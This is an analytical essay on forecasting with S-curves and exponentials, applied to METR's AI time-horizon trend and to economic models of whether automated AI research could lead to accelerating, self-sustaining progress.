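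Suppose a product's share of a market rises from 5% to 10% in three years. The ratio of its share to the rest of the market rises from 0.053 to 0.111, or about 28% a year. If the ratio keeps growing at that rate, the product will have half the market in another 8.8 years. If the first share was really 5.5%, it will take 10.2 years, so a 10% error in one measurement changes the forecast by less than a year and a half. Much smaller errors can hide a tenfold difference in the ceiling when its value is unknown.

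But 100% is only an upper limit, and a new product may never reach it. One of Fisher and Pry's examples was margarine replacing butter, and Americans now eat more butter than margarine. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) also criticises the model for treating progress as mere competition, when technologies interact in other ways too.

Epidemics also have a natural limit. In the simplest models, if each infected person would infect R₀ others in a population with no immunity, herd immunity arrives once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has been infected. That share is half if R₀ is 2 and two-thirds if R₀ is 3. Uncertainty about R₀ therefore changes the forecast by a modest factor, at least if people mix evenly and don't change their behaviour.

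Knowing the upper limit does not help forecasters who still estimate it from early case counts. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that used a logistic model and machine learning to predict that COVID-19 infections worldwide would total 14.12 million. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Logistic curves had fitted the earlier Chinese outbreaks well, but only after the fact.

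Another proposed rule is that forecasts become reliable once a quantity passes a third of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues would trust this only if independent evidence establishes the ceiling. Otherwise the rule is circular, because a fitted ceiling that is too low makes the data seem to cover more of the curve than they do.

### Do exponentials forecast better?

Exponential trends have forecast technology costs well, although nobody seems to have tested them against S-curves on the same large dataset. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each rule to the data up to some past year, then compared its forecasts with what happened next (hindcasting).

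The best rule was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. A general form of Moore's Law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as good. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially too. If cost falls 10% a year and cumulative production doubles every three years, cost falls 27% with each doubling, and both rules give the same forecast. They would diverge if production levelled off, because only Wright's law would then predict slower cost reductions. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later study, also found that Wright's law was only slightly better and that the two usually erred in the same direction.

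One of the six rules combined time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their main comparison. They took this as a sign of overfitting, in which a flexible formula matches both the trend and random fluctuations. An S-curve also has one more parameter than an exponential, the ceiling, so it may have the same weakness.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly exponential forecasts go wrong. They made over 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the previous five yearly changes in cost. In the basic version of their model, the average squared error grows in proportion to

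τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past changes used. The first term comes from random shocks, which add up over time, and the second from misjudging the trend. With m = 5, the sum is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead, so the typical error roughly triples. The actual errors grew at about this rate but were larger throughout, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another.

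Forecast ranges are wide even with a long record. Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of price changes for solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. They forecast a 2030 price of about $0.15 per watt, with a two-in-three chance that it will be between $0.05 and $0.42 and a 5% chance that it will be at least as high as in 2013.

These results somewhat overstate how well exponentials forecast. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which ones to leave out. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, where they had less data, progress was slightly slower than predicted, which is some evidence of bias. One would expect this if a few of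 the trends had begun to slow.

### Which curve to trust

An S-curve forecast is reliable when independent evidence fixes the ceiling and growth has already covered much of the distance to it. Without such evidence, forecasters should at least wait until growth is well past its inflection point. The US population shows why they should then keep checking that percentage growth is still falling as the curve requires.

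An exponential is the better choice for the next ten years or so if percentage growth has been steady and none of its drivers is about to run out. The forecast should include a range that widens with time. The hindcasts support this only for the cost of technologies that were improving, and they don't justify extending an exponential for fifty years.

Neither curve shows when a steady trend will end. Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's Law for someone who knows nothing about the process behind the trend. Under this law, a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. In one common version, the chance that a trend n years old will end within the next t years is t/(n + t). A 20-year-old trend then has a 20% chance of ending within five years and a 50% chance within 20.

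This rule assumes that today is a random moment in the trend's life, and Sandberg and colleagues advise caution in applying similar reasoning to inflection points. The answer also depends on when the trend began. If the forecaster decides the trend is only ten years old, the chance it will end within five years rises from 20% to 33%.

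## Which curve describes recent AI progress?

An exponential curve best describes recent AI progress, at least on software tasks that a computer can grade. The length of task that leading AI models can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same data and concluded that growth had already passed its inflection point. Within weeks, new models were far above that curve. Forecasts of ever-faster growth, on the other hand, have overestimated progress.

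This answer depends on measuring progress by how long a person would take to do the same task. The same progress is close to a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and an S-curve on a single test with a maximum score.

### How METR gets a trend from task lengths

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Unlike a test score, a time horizon has no maximum, so it can show whether growth is exponential.

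METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on each task about six times and fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = a − b·log₂(t)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, a reflects the model's ability, and b measures how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t that makes the right side zero. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, which put its horizon at 137 minutes for a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes for 80%.

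A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and the model's chance of success varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

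METR then plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, the points from 2019 to March 2025 lay close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted much worse. METR rejected a logistic curve because it saw no slowdown, and the curve's ceiling can't be estimated reliably until growth slows.

### How fast is the horizon doubling?

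The doubling time has roughly halved since the original study. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in early 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's chart with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

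| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Before METR enlarged its task suite in early 2026, a LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated tenfold yearly growth. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown yet, although the two estimates may cover different periods.

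Estimates of individual models' horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR can't tell how far a model's ability extends unless the model fails some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved some of the hardest in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time.

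The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it lacked enough valid human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. The trend would change if the percentage error grew with task length. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

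The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated each task's difficulty for AI models based on which models solved it. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

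This doesn't overturn the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled results almost matched METR's original chart. But they see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same pattern. The horizon could rise sharply with little change in ability if difficulty barely increases between 40-hour and 400-hour tasks, or stall while models keep improving if difficulty increases steeply.

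### An S-curve that levelled off too soon

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models, each the best available when it came out, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

The new S-curve seemed to fit far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. Judging by the sizes of the horizons, these figures are in square minutes, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes, respectively.

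Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% gives an error of 16 minutes, or 256 when squared. Estimating GPT-4's 4-minute horizon at 8 minutes is a twofold miss, but its squared error is only 16. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which makes the twofold miss count about 50 times as much as the 10% one. Its exponential therefore had to fit all seven years of data, while the S-curve mainly had to fit the last year.

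The S-curve also has an extra adjustable number, its ceiling, so a better fit to past data is weak evidence for it. A fairer test is which curve better predicts data from models left out of the fit.

Ge and colleagues don't state a ceiling, but it is twice the horizon at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before the inflection point, had a horizon of 92 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released a month after it, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The ceiling must therefore have been roughly 200 minutes.

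METR had already published a longer horizon than that. On 4 February 2026, five days before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, it added GPT-5.2 to its chart, at about six hours according to Lee's figures. Opus 4.6 followed on 20 February at 12 hours. Part of the jump comes from METR's larger task suite, which also raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 minutes to about three hours. But raising the S-curve's ceiling by the same proportion gives only about four and a half hours, which is below the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6. The working week reported in November is about nine times this adjusted ceiling.

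### Multiplying two S-curves

Ge and colleagues had a better argument than the single S-curve. They suggested that two technologies had driven progress, and that one of them had already levelled off. In their second model, a system's horizon is proportional to

base × (1 + c·reasoning)

where "base" is the ability that comes from larger models and more data, "reasoning" is the ability that comes from training models to think step by step, and c is a constant. Both follow S-curves. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

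A product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time. Suppose two technologies each multiply ability by 1.5 a year at first, so that together they multiply it by 2.25. When the first levels off, growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, and when the second does, growth stops. Ge and colleagues proved a general version of this result and concluded that exponential growth can continue only if new breakthroughs keep arriving. Successive generations of aircraft kept the airspeed record rising in the same way.

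In this simple example, growth slows as soon as the first technology levels off. But in METR's data, the doubling time for AI time horizons got shorter. The model can fit that data only if reasoning raised horizons faster than larger base models ever had.

Data from OpenAI support the idea that base ability stalled for a while. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes the company's figures for how well its models predict text before any training in reasoning. Predictions barely improved from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 almost three years later. But they began improving again with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large. If these figures are right, base ability had not reached its limit. Ord worries that this pattern may be an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

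Ge and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their analysis. They tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to, and they call their comparison of errors unfair because they fitted the curves by minimising different quantities. Their model multiplies base ability by reasoning, an assumption nobody has validated, and leaves out other sources of progress. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and wanted mainly to show that forecasts of it are fragile.

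*Position*, the later version for the machine learning conference ICML, changes the preprint's title from a question about whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially to a statement that they are not. Its abstract makes the same claims about both models and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. By that standard, the single S-curve has failed its first test, but the general idea of overlapping technologies remains plausible.

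### How long should the trend last?

Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in May 2026 on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but sees no reason to expect this at the moment someone fits a curve. He argues that anyone who expects a slowdown soon should either model what drives progress, such as data centre growth and better algorithms, or treat AI as a black box and use Lindy's Law, which estimates how long a trend will continue from how long it has already lasted. He dates the trend from 2019, which gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years.

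But Alexander's version of the rule counts from the last time a trend changed shape, and the horizon began to double faster in 2024. By that count, the trend is about two years old and has an even chance of changing within the next two years. That change could be another speedup. Alexander's stronger point is that a forecast of a slowdown needs a cause, which the single S-curve lacked.

### Is growth faster than exponential?

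*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, relied partly on a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. As in Solomonoff's example, the horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date, which on this curve comes after ten times the first doubling time.

The blogger titotal criticised this curve in 2025, partly because its forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, a model with a 10-minute horizon reaches a working month after ten doublings, or 33 months. A model with a 0.6-second horizon needs twenty doublings, but these take only 44 months. On an ordinary exponential, the second model would take twice as long as the first. Most of the forecast therefore comes from the assumed 10% rather than from measurements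 of AI.

The curve projected that AI models would complete four-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by the end of 2025. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in early 2026, only a few months late, although METR's change of task suite probably helped. Some readers had dismissed the curve too early. A commenter replying to tdo, for example, took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against it.

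Measured progress has since fallen behind the forecast. Naam reports that *AI 2027* predicted models would complete months-long tasks by late 2026. The reported horizon for GPT-6 Astra is a working week, and METR's headline figures require only a 50% success rate. The data are not far above the exponential, as they would have to be by this stage if progress were following a curve heading for infinity.

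Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of growth more systematically. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, predicted the following months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated. It did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to write working machine learning code.

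Progress accelerated on the first three measures. The best forecasts generally came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several continuously accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because companies have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. Its record before reasoning models was also short.

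The two straight lines suggest that the pace of growth changed once and then held steady, much like one of Hanson's steps between growth modes. Epoch AI's eight candidates did not include an S-curve, so its test is better evidence about acceleration than about an eventual ceiling.

The pace may have changed again since October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. He concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors.

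OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against 14 points in Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024. That is 17% faster, though the two versions of the index may differ. There is good evidence for one change of pace in 2024, but not yet for continuous acceleration.

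### The unit decides the shape

A steady rise of 14 ECI points a year is linear, but it corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Naam cites a rule of thumb that every five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or about sevenfold growth a year. OpenAI's 16.4 points would mean nearly tenfold growth, close to the latest pace on METR's chart.

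The same progress follows an S-curve when measured by success on a fixed set of tasks. On METR's curve for GPT-5, each halving of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. Suppose this holds for later models and a model starts with a 50% horizon of 10 minutes.

| Year | ECI points gained | 50% time horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 minutes | 4% |
| 1 | 14 | 70 minutes | 17% |
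| 2 | 28 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 42 | 56 hours | 83% |
| 4 | 56 | 390 hours | 96% |

Progress slows sharply after year 3 when measured by the last column alone, but the horizon makes its largest gain so far in year 4, and both are correct readings of the data.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "AI is hitting a wall" are impossible to settle, because they need a scale on which each step is an equal gain in ability, as each degree Celsius is an equal rise in temperature, and no such scale exists for AI. He is right about ability in general. But a narrower measure, such as the length of task a company can hand to an AI model, has a natural unit, in this case time. Its growth rate is meaningful even if nobody can say how much "smarter" the model has become.

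Whether returns appear to diminish depends on the unit used to measure progress. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year. If the time horizon grows tenfold over the same year, each dollar of training buys nearly three times as many hours of horizon as it did a year earlier. But each additional ECI point costs about 9% more than the last. On both measures, the steady trend has depended on rapidly growing budgets, so it doesn't show what would happen if spending stopped rising.

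### Does the trend hold for real research?

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can check the answers to most of them. Real work is messier, and METR found that models' work fares much worse when people judge it as a whole than when a program scores it.

The best evidence from real work comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

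In October the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the task length for a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Extrapolating from how success varied with task length in each month gives a doubling time of three to five months, in line with METR's. This estimate is rough because it uses only four numbers, and researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

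Naam reaches a gloomier conclusion from the 80% horizon, the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he puts it at about 16 minutes for OpenAI. Figures that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model give about nine minutes. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

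Both results can be true if agents have become much better at long tasks they used to fail, but only slightly more reliable on short ones. If the gap stays at 33-fold, which is only about five doublings, agents would reach the benchmark's level on real work about 18 months later. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam believes, the delay grows too, and METR's chart becomes a poor guide to when AI could take over research.

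METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. Until some models design useful tests, METR has no trend to fit for that kind of work.

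## Can automated AI research outrun diminishing returns?

Automated AI research can outrun diminishing returns if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles AI efficiency. Published estimates of r, the number of times efficiency doubles per doubling of effort, are mostly near the threshold of 1, and their error ranges usually include values above and below it. AI would also have to do most of the research. By one rough calculation, the feedback from AI into AI research was still too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026. But an outside assessment has since found that the pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI.

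### When does progress speed up?

In Jones's research equation, dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β), people supply the research effort R. Suppose AI systems supply all of it instead. How much research they do depends on their computing power, K, and on how much research they get out of each unit of it, A. So R = K·A. If K stays fixed, it only changes the constant in front, and the equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

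This is the growth law dA/dt = k·A^p with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if p is above 1, which happens when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1. Growth is exponential when r equals 1. When r is below 1, the growth rate falls but A keeps rising.

Doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find. With λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^β times as much research as the last. If r is 0.7, that is 2.7 times as much, so AI systems working twice as fast take 1.35 times as long to finish the next doubling. If r is 1.4, it is only 1.64 times as much, and they take 0.82 times as long.

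| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16.2 months | 9.8 months |
| Third | 21.7 months | 8.1 months |
| All three | 49.9 months | 29.9 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both columns. At r = 1.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 64% more research than the one before, but research effort rises by 100%, so progress speeds up. Even at r = 0.7, efficiency rises eightfold in just over four years without additional chips.

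Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5 for chip density and about 0.3 for the US economy, so we can't infer from other fields whether AI's r is above or below 1. The choice of units matters less for AI than for those fields, because A has to measure how much research a unit of computing power can do.

### Estimates of r

With steady growth, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, so researchers can estimate it from past data.

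Tadepalli collects several such estimates. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used the history of computer chess. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked at different fields and compared how quickly efficiency had doubled with how quickly research inputs had grown. Two later studies, one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and the other by Ho and Parker Whitfill, used computer vision, and the second also covered language models.

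| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in different fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

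Tadepalli calculated the chess range from a standard error of 0.15. The range includes 1, so even the lowest estimate doesn't rule out acceleration. Of the older estimates, the one for language models is the most relevant and the highest, but its lower bound is barely above 1.

Eth, Davidson and Houlden measured efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model. Tadepalli's own estimate looks mainly at the computing power needed to run one, because that determines how many AI researchers a fixed number of chips can support. He estimates that this efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives his r of 1.07.

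Small changes to either number move the result across the threshold. Tadepalli's preferred source for running costs implies that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, which would give an r of 1.36. He pools this estimate with three based on training, partly because it relies on a few models over a short period. But AI companies have expanded their computing power for experiments as well as their staff. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and if research effort grew that fast, r would be only 0.77.

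These estimates also describe a time when people did most of the research, and AI researchers may duplicate each other's work more than people do. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster but does much less to make harder problems solvable. If λ were half as large for copies of an AI model as for people, Tadepalli's r would fall from 1.07 to about 0.5.

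Naam concedes that there is little experimental data on this. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, points out that many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. One success doesn't show how returns change as the number of agents grows, but it is some evidence that parallel agents can help with difficult problems.

### When AI can do only some of the tasks

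The equation behind r treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His model divides research into many tasks, all of which must be done. Progress in AI improves both "capability", the share of tasks that AI can perform at all, and "efficiency", the amount of work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

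If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster and then waits for people to do the rest. Tadepalli's model puts an upper limit on how much automation can multiply research output:

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how well more work on one task can make up for less work on another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks (α = 0.9). If tasks can't substitute for each other at all (σ = 0), research output can rise at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. At Tadepalli's preferred value of σ = 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. Thorstad's conclusion depends heavily on how well research tasks can substitute for each other. At both values of σ, the limit rises as AI takes over more tasks.

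If AI improves only in capability, it can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. In effect, the company has a fixed number of AI researchers, and in Jones's model a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth, let alone acceleration.

For efficiency, Tadepalli uses the r of 1.07 above. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizons and task lengths. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still requires people. If half of the work requires people, one doubling cuts that share to 20% and the next cuts it to 8%. He counts only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from better software, because he is asking what happens when computing power is fixed. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

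A capability return of 3.45 leaves a large margin for error. Even with σ at zero, the same formula gives 1.35. But the estimate relies on 96 tasks with clear instructions and assumes that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks. It also assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, which was not true of GPT-5 in METR's tests. If researchers spend much of their time on long, vague problems such as choosing what to study, the true capability return is lower.

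Tadepalli then drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the input ranges, which he chose to span the published evidence, and the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

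The simulation is more useful for showing which measurements are needed. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but did so in 85% of draws in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

### How strong is the feedback now?

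Tadepalli's condition describes where automated research leads in the long run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the feedback at present, when people still do much of the work. They express its strength as a product of three numbers:

- the growth in efficiency for a given growth in research effort, which is r
- the growth in research effort from each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
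- the number of ECI points that come from a given growth in efficiency

Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third number at 6.5 from Epoch AI's data, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. Those 4.5 points must then double research effort to sustain the cycle, an increase of about 15% per point.

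The estimate of how much research effort actually rises is rough, because there was almost no direct evidence. It relies on a staff survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the ECI than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, or a little under 60% of the required strength.

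Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Even a twofold gain would lower the estimate to about 4% per point. Research output also depends on computing power, not only on engineers' productivity.

However, the average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and recent steps may likewise have helped far more than earlier ones. In a note on METR's website, two of the paper's nine authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

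Naam is more sceptical. He argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate that less than a doubling would be enough. In their formula, a loop as weak as Naam suggests would mean that AI had raised total research effort by only about 30–60% since February 2025, not fourfold.

According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam bases his case partly on OpenAI data showing that AI can reliably automate only short pieces of research. He also argues that each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last did, and that faster progress will require exponentially more chips and money. His remaining argument, that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, was reasonable in September but has been much weaker since METR's study of Anthropic.

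The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have also estimated a model of AI research. They conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find, which they think makes an explosion less likely. But every model here already includes that effect, and the result depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

### Feedback through chips and investment

Better AI can also help design chips and earn money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that make each other more productive, together with an economy that reinvests part of its output in research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is stronger than diminishing returns, even if no single field could accelerate alone.

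A made-up example shows how this can happen. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and B the performance of chips, and suppose that

dA/dt = A^0.7 · B^0.4

dB/dt = B^0.7 · A^0.4

If chips stop improving, software follows the growth law with p = 0.7 and its growth rate falls. The same is true of chips if software stops improving. But if both improve and A and B start out equal, they stay equal, and each follows dA/dt = A^1.1. Growth is then hyperbolic, even though each field alone has diminishing returns.

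Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When they assumed that AI fully automates software research but only 5% of research in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as AI took over new tasks fast enough.

The simulation starts from full automation of software research, which no company has achieved. It also relies partly on the economic loop, which so far is hard to see outside the AI industry. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Within the industry, revenue is about tripling each year, but outside investors still pay for much of AI companies' spending. So for now, the investment loop depends on what investors expect AI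 to earn as well as what it earns.

Cunningham and colleagues left these loops out of their main calculation because they expect them to be slower. Building chip factories and power plants takes years, while a company can install better software on all of its computers within days.

### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much of the research AI is doing. Cunningham and colleagues offer another formula for the gain in research effort per ECI point that doesn't depend on surveys. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by the value of improving them. From a 2023 study, they infer that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15–30% more copies of the same model.

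| Share of research spending on running AI | Gain in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5–3% |
| 50% | 7.5–15% |
| 100% | 15–30% |

The threshold is about 15%. With a share of 10%, the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to reach it, which happens to match Naam's figure, while with a share of 100% it would already be at or above the threshold. Someone who doubts the present loop and someone who expects acceleration after full automation could therefore both be right. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on the actual share, and the study behind the 15–30% figure used much older models.

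The models also treat computing power differently. Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power, while Davidson and colleagues let it grow as AI makes money, which makes explosive growth easier to get.

Estimates of efficiency growth for language models range from threefold a year for training alone to tenfold for the whole process of developing a model. With research effort growing 2.4-fold a year, threefold growth gives an r of about 1.3 and tenfold growth about 2.7. The higher estimates would make acceleration likely once AI does the research, if they measure how efficiently AI researchers run rather than how easily competitors can catch up.

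### Has progress already sped up?

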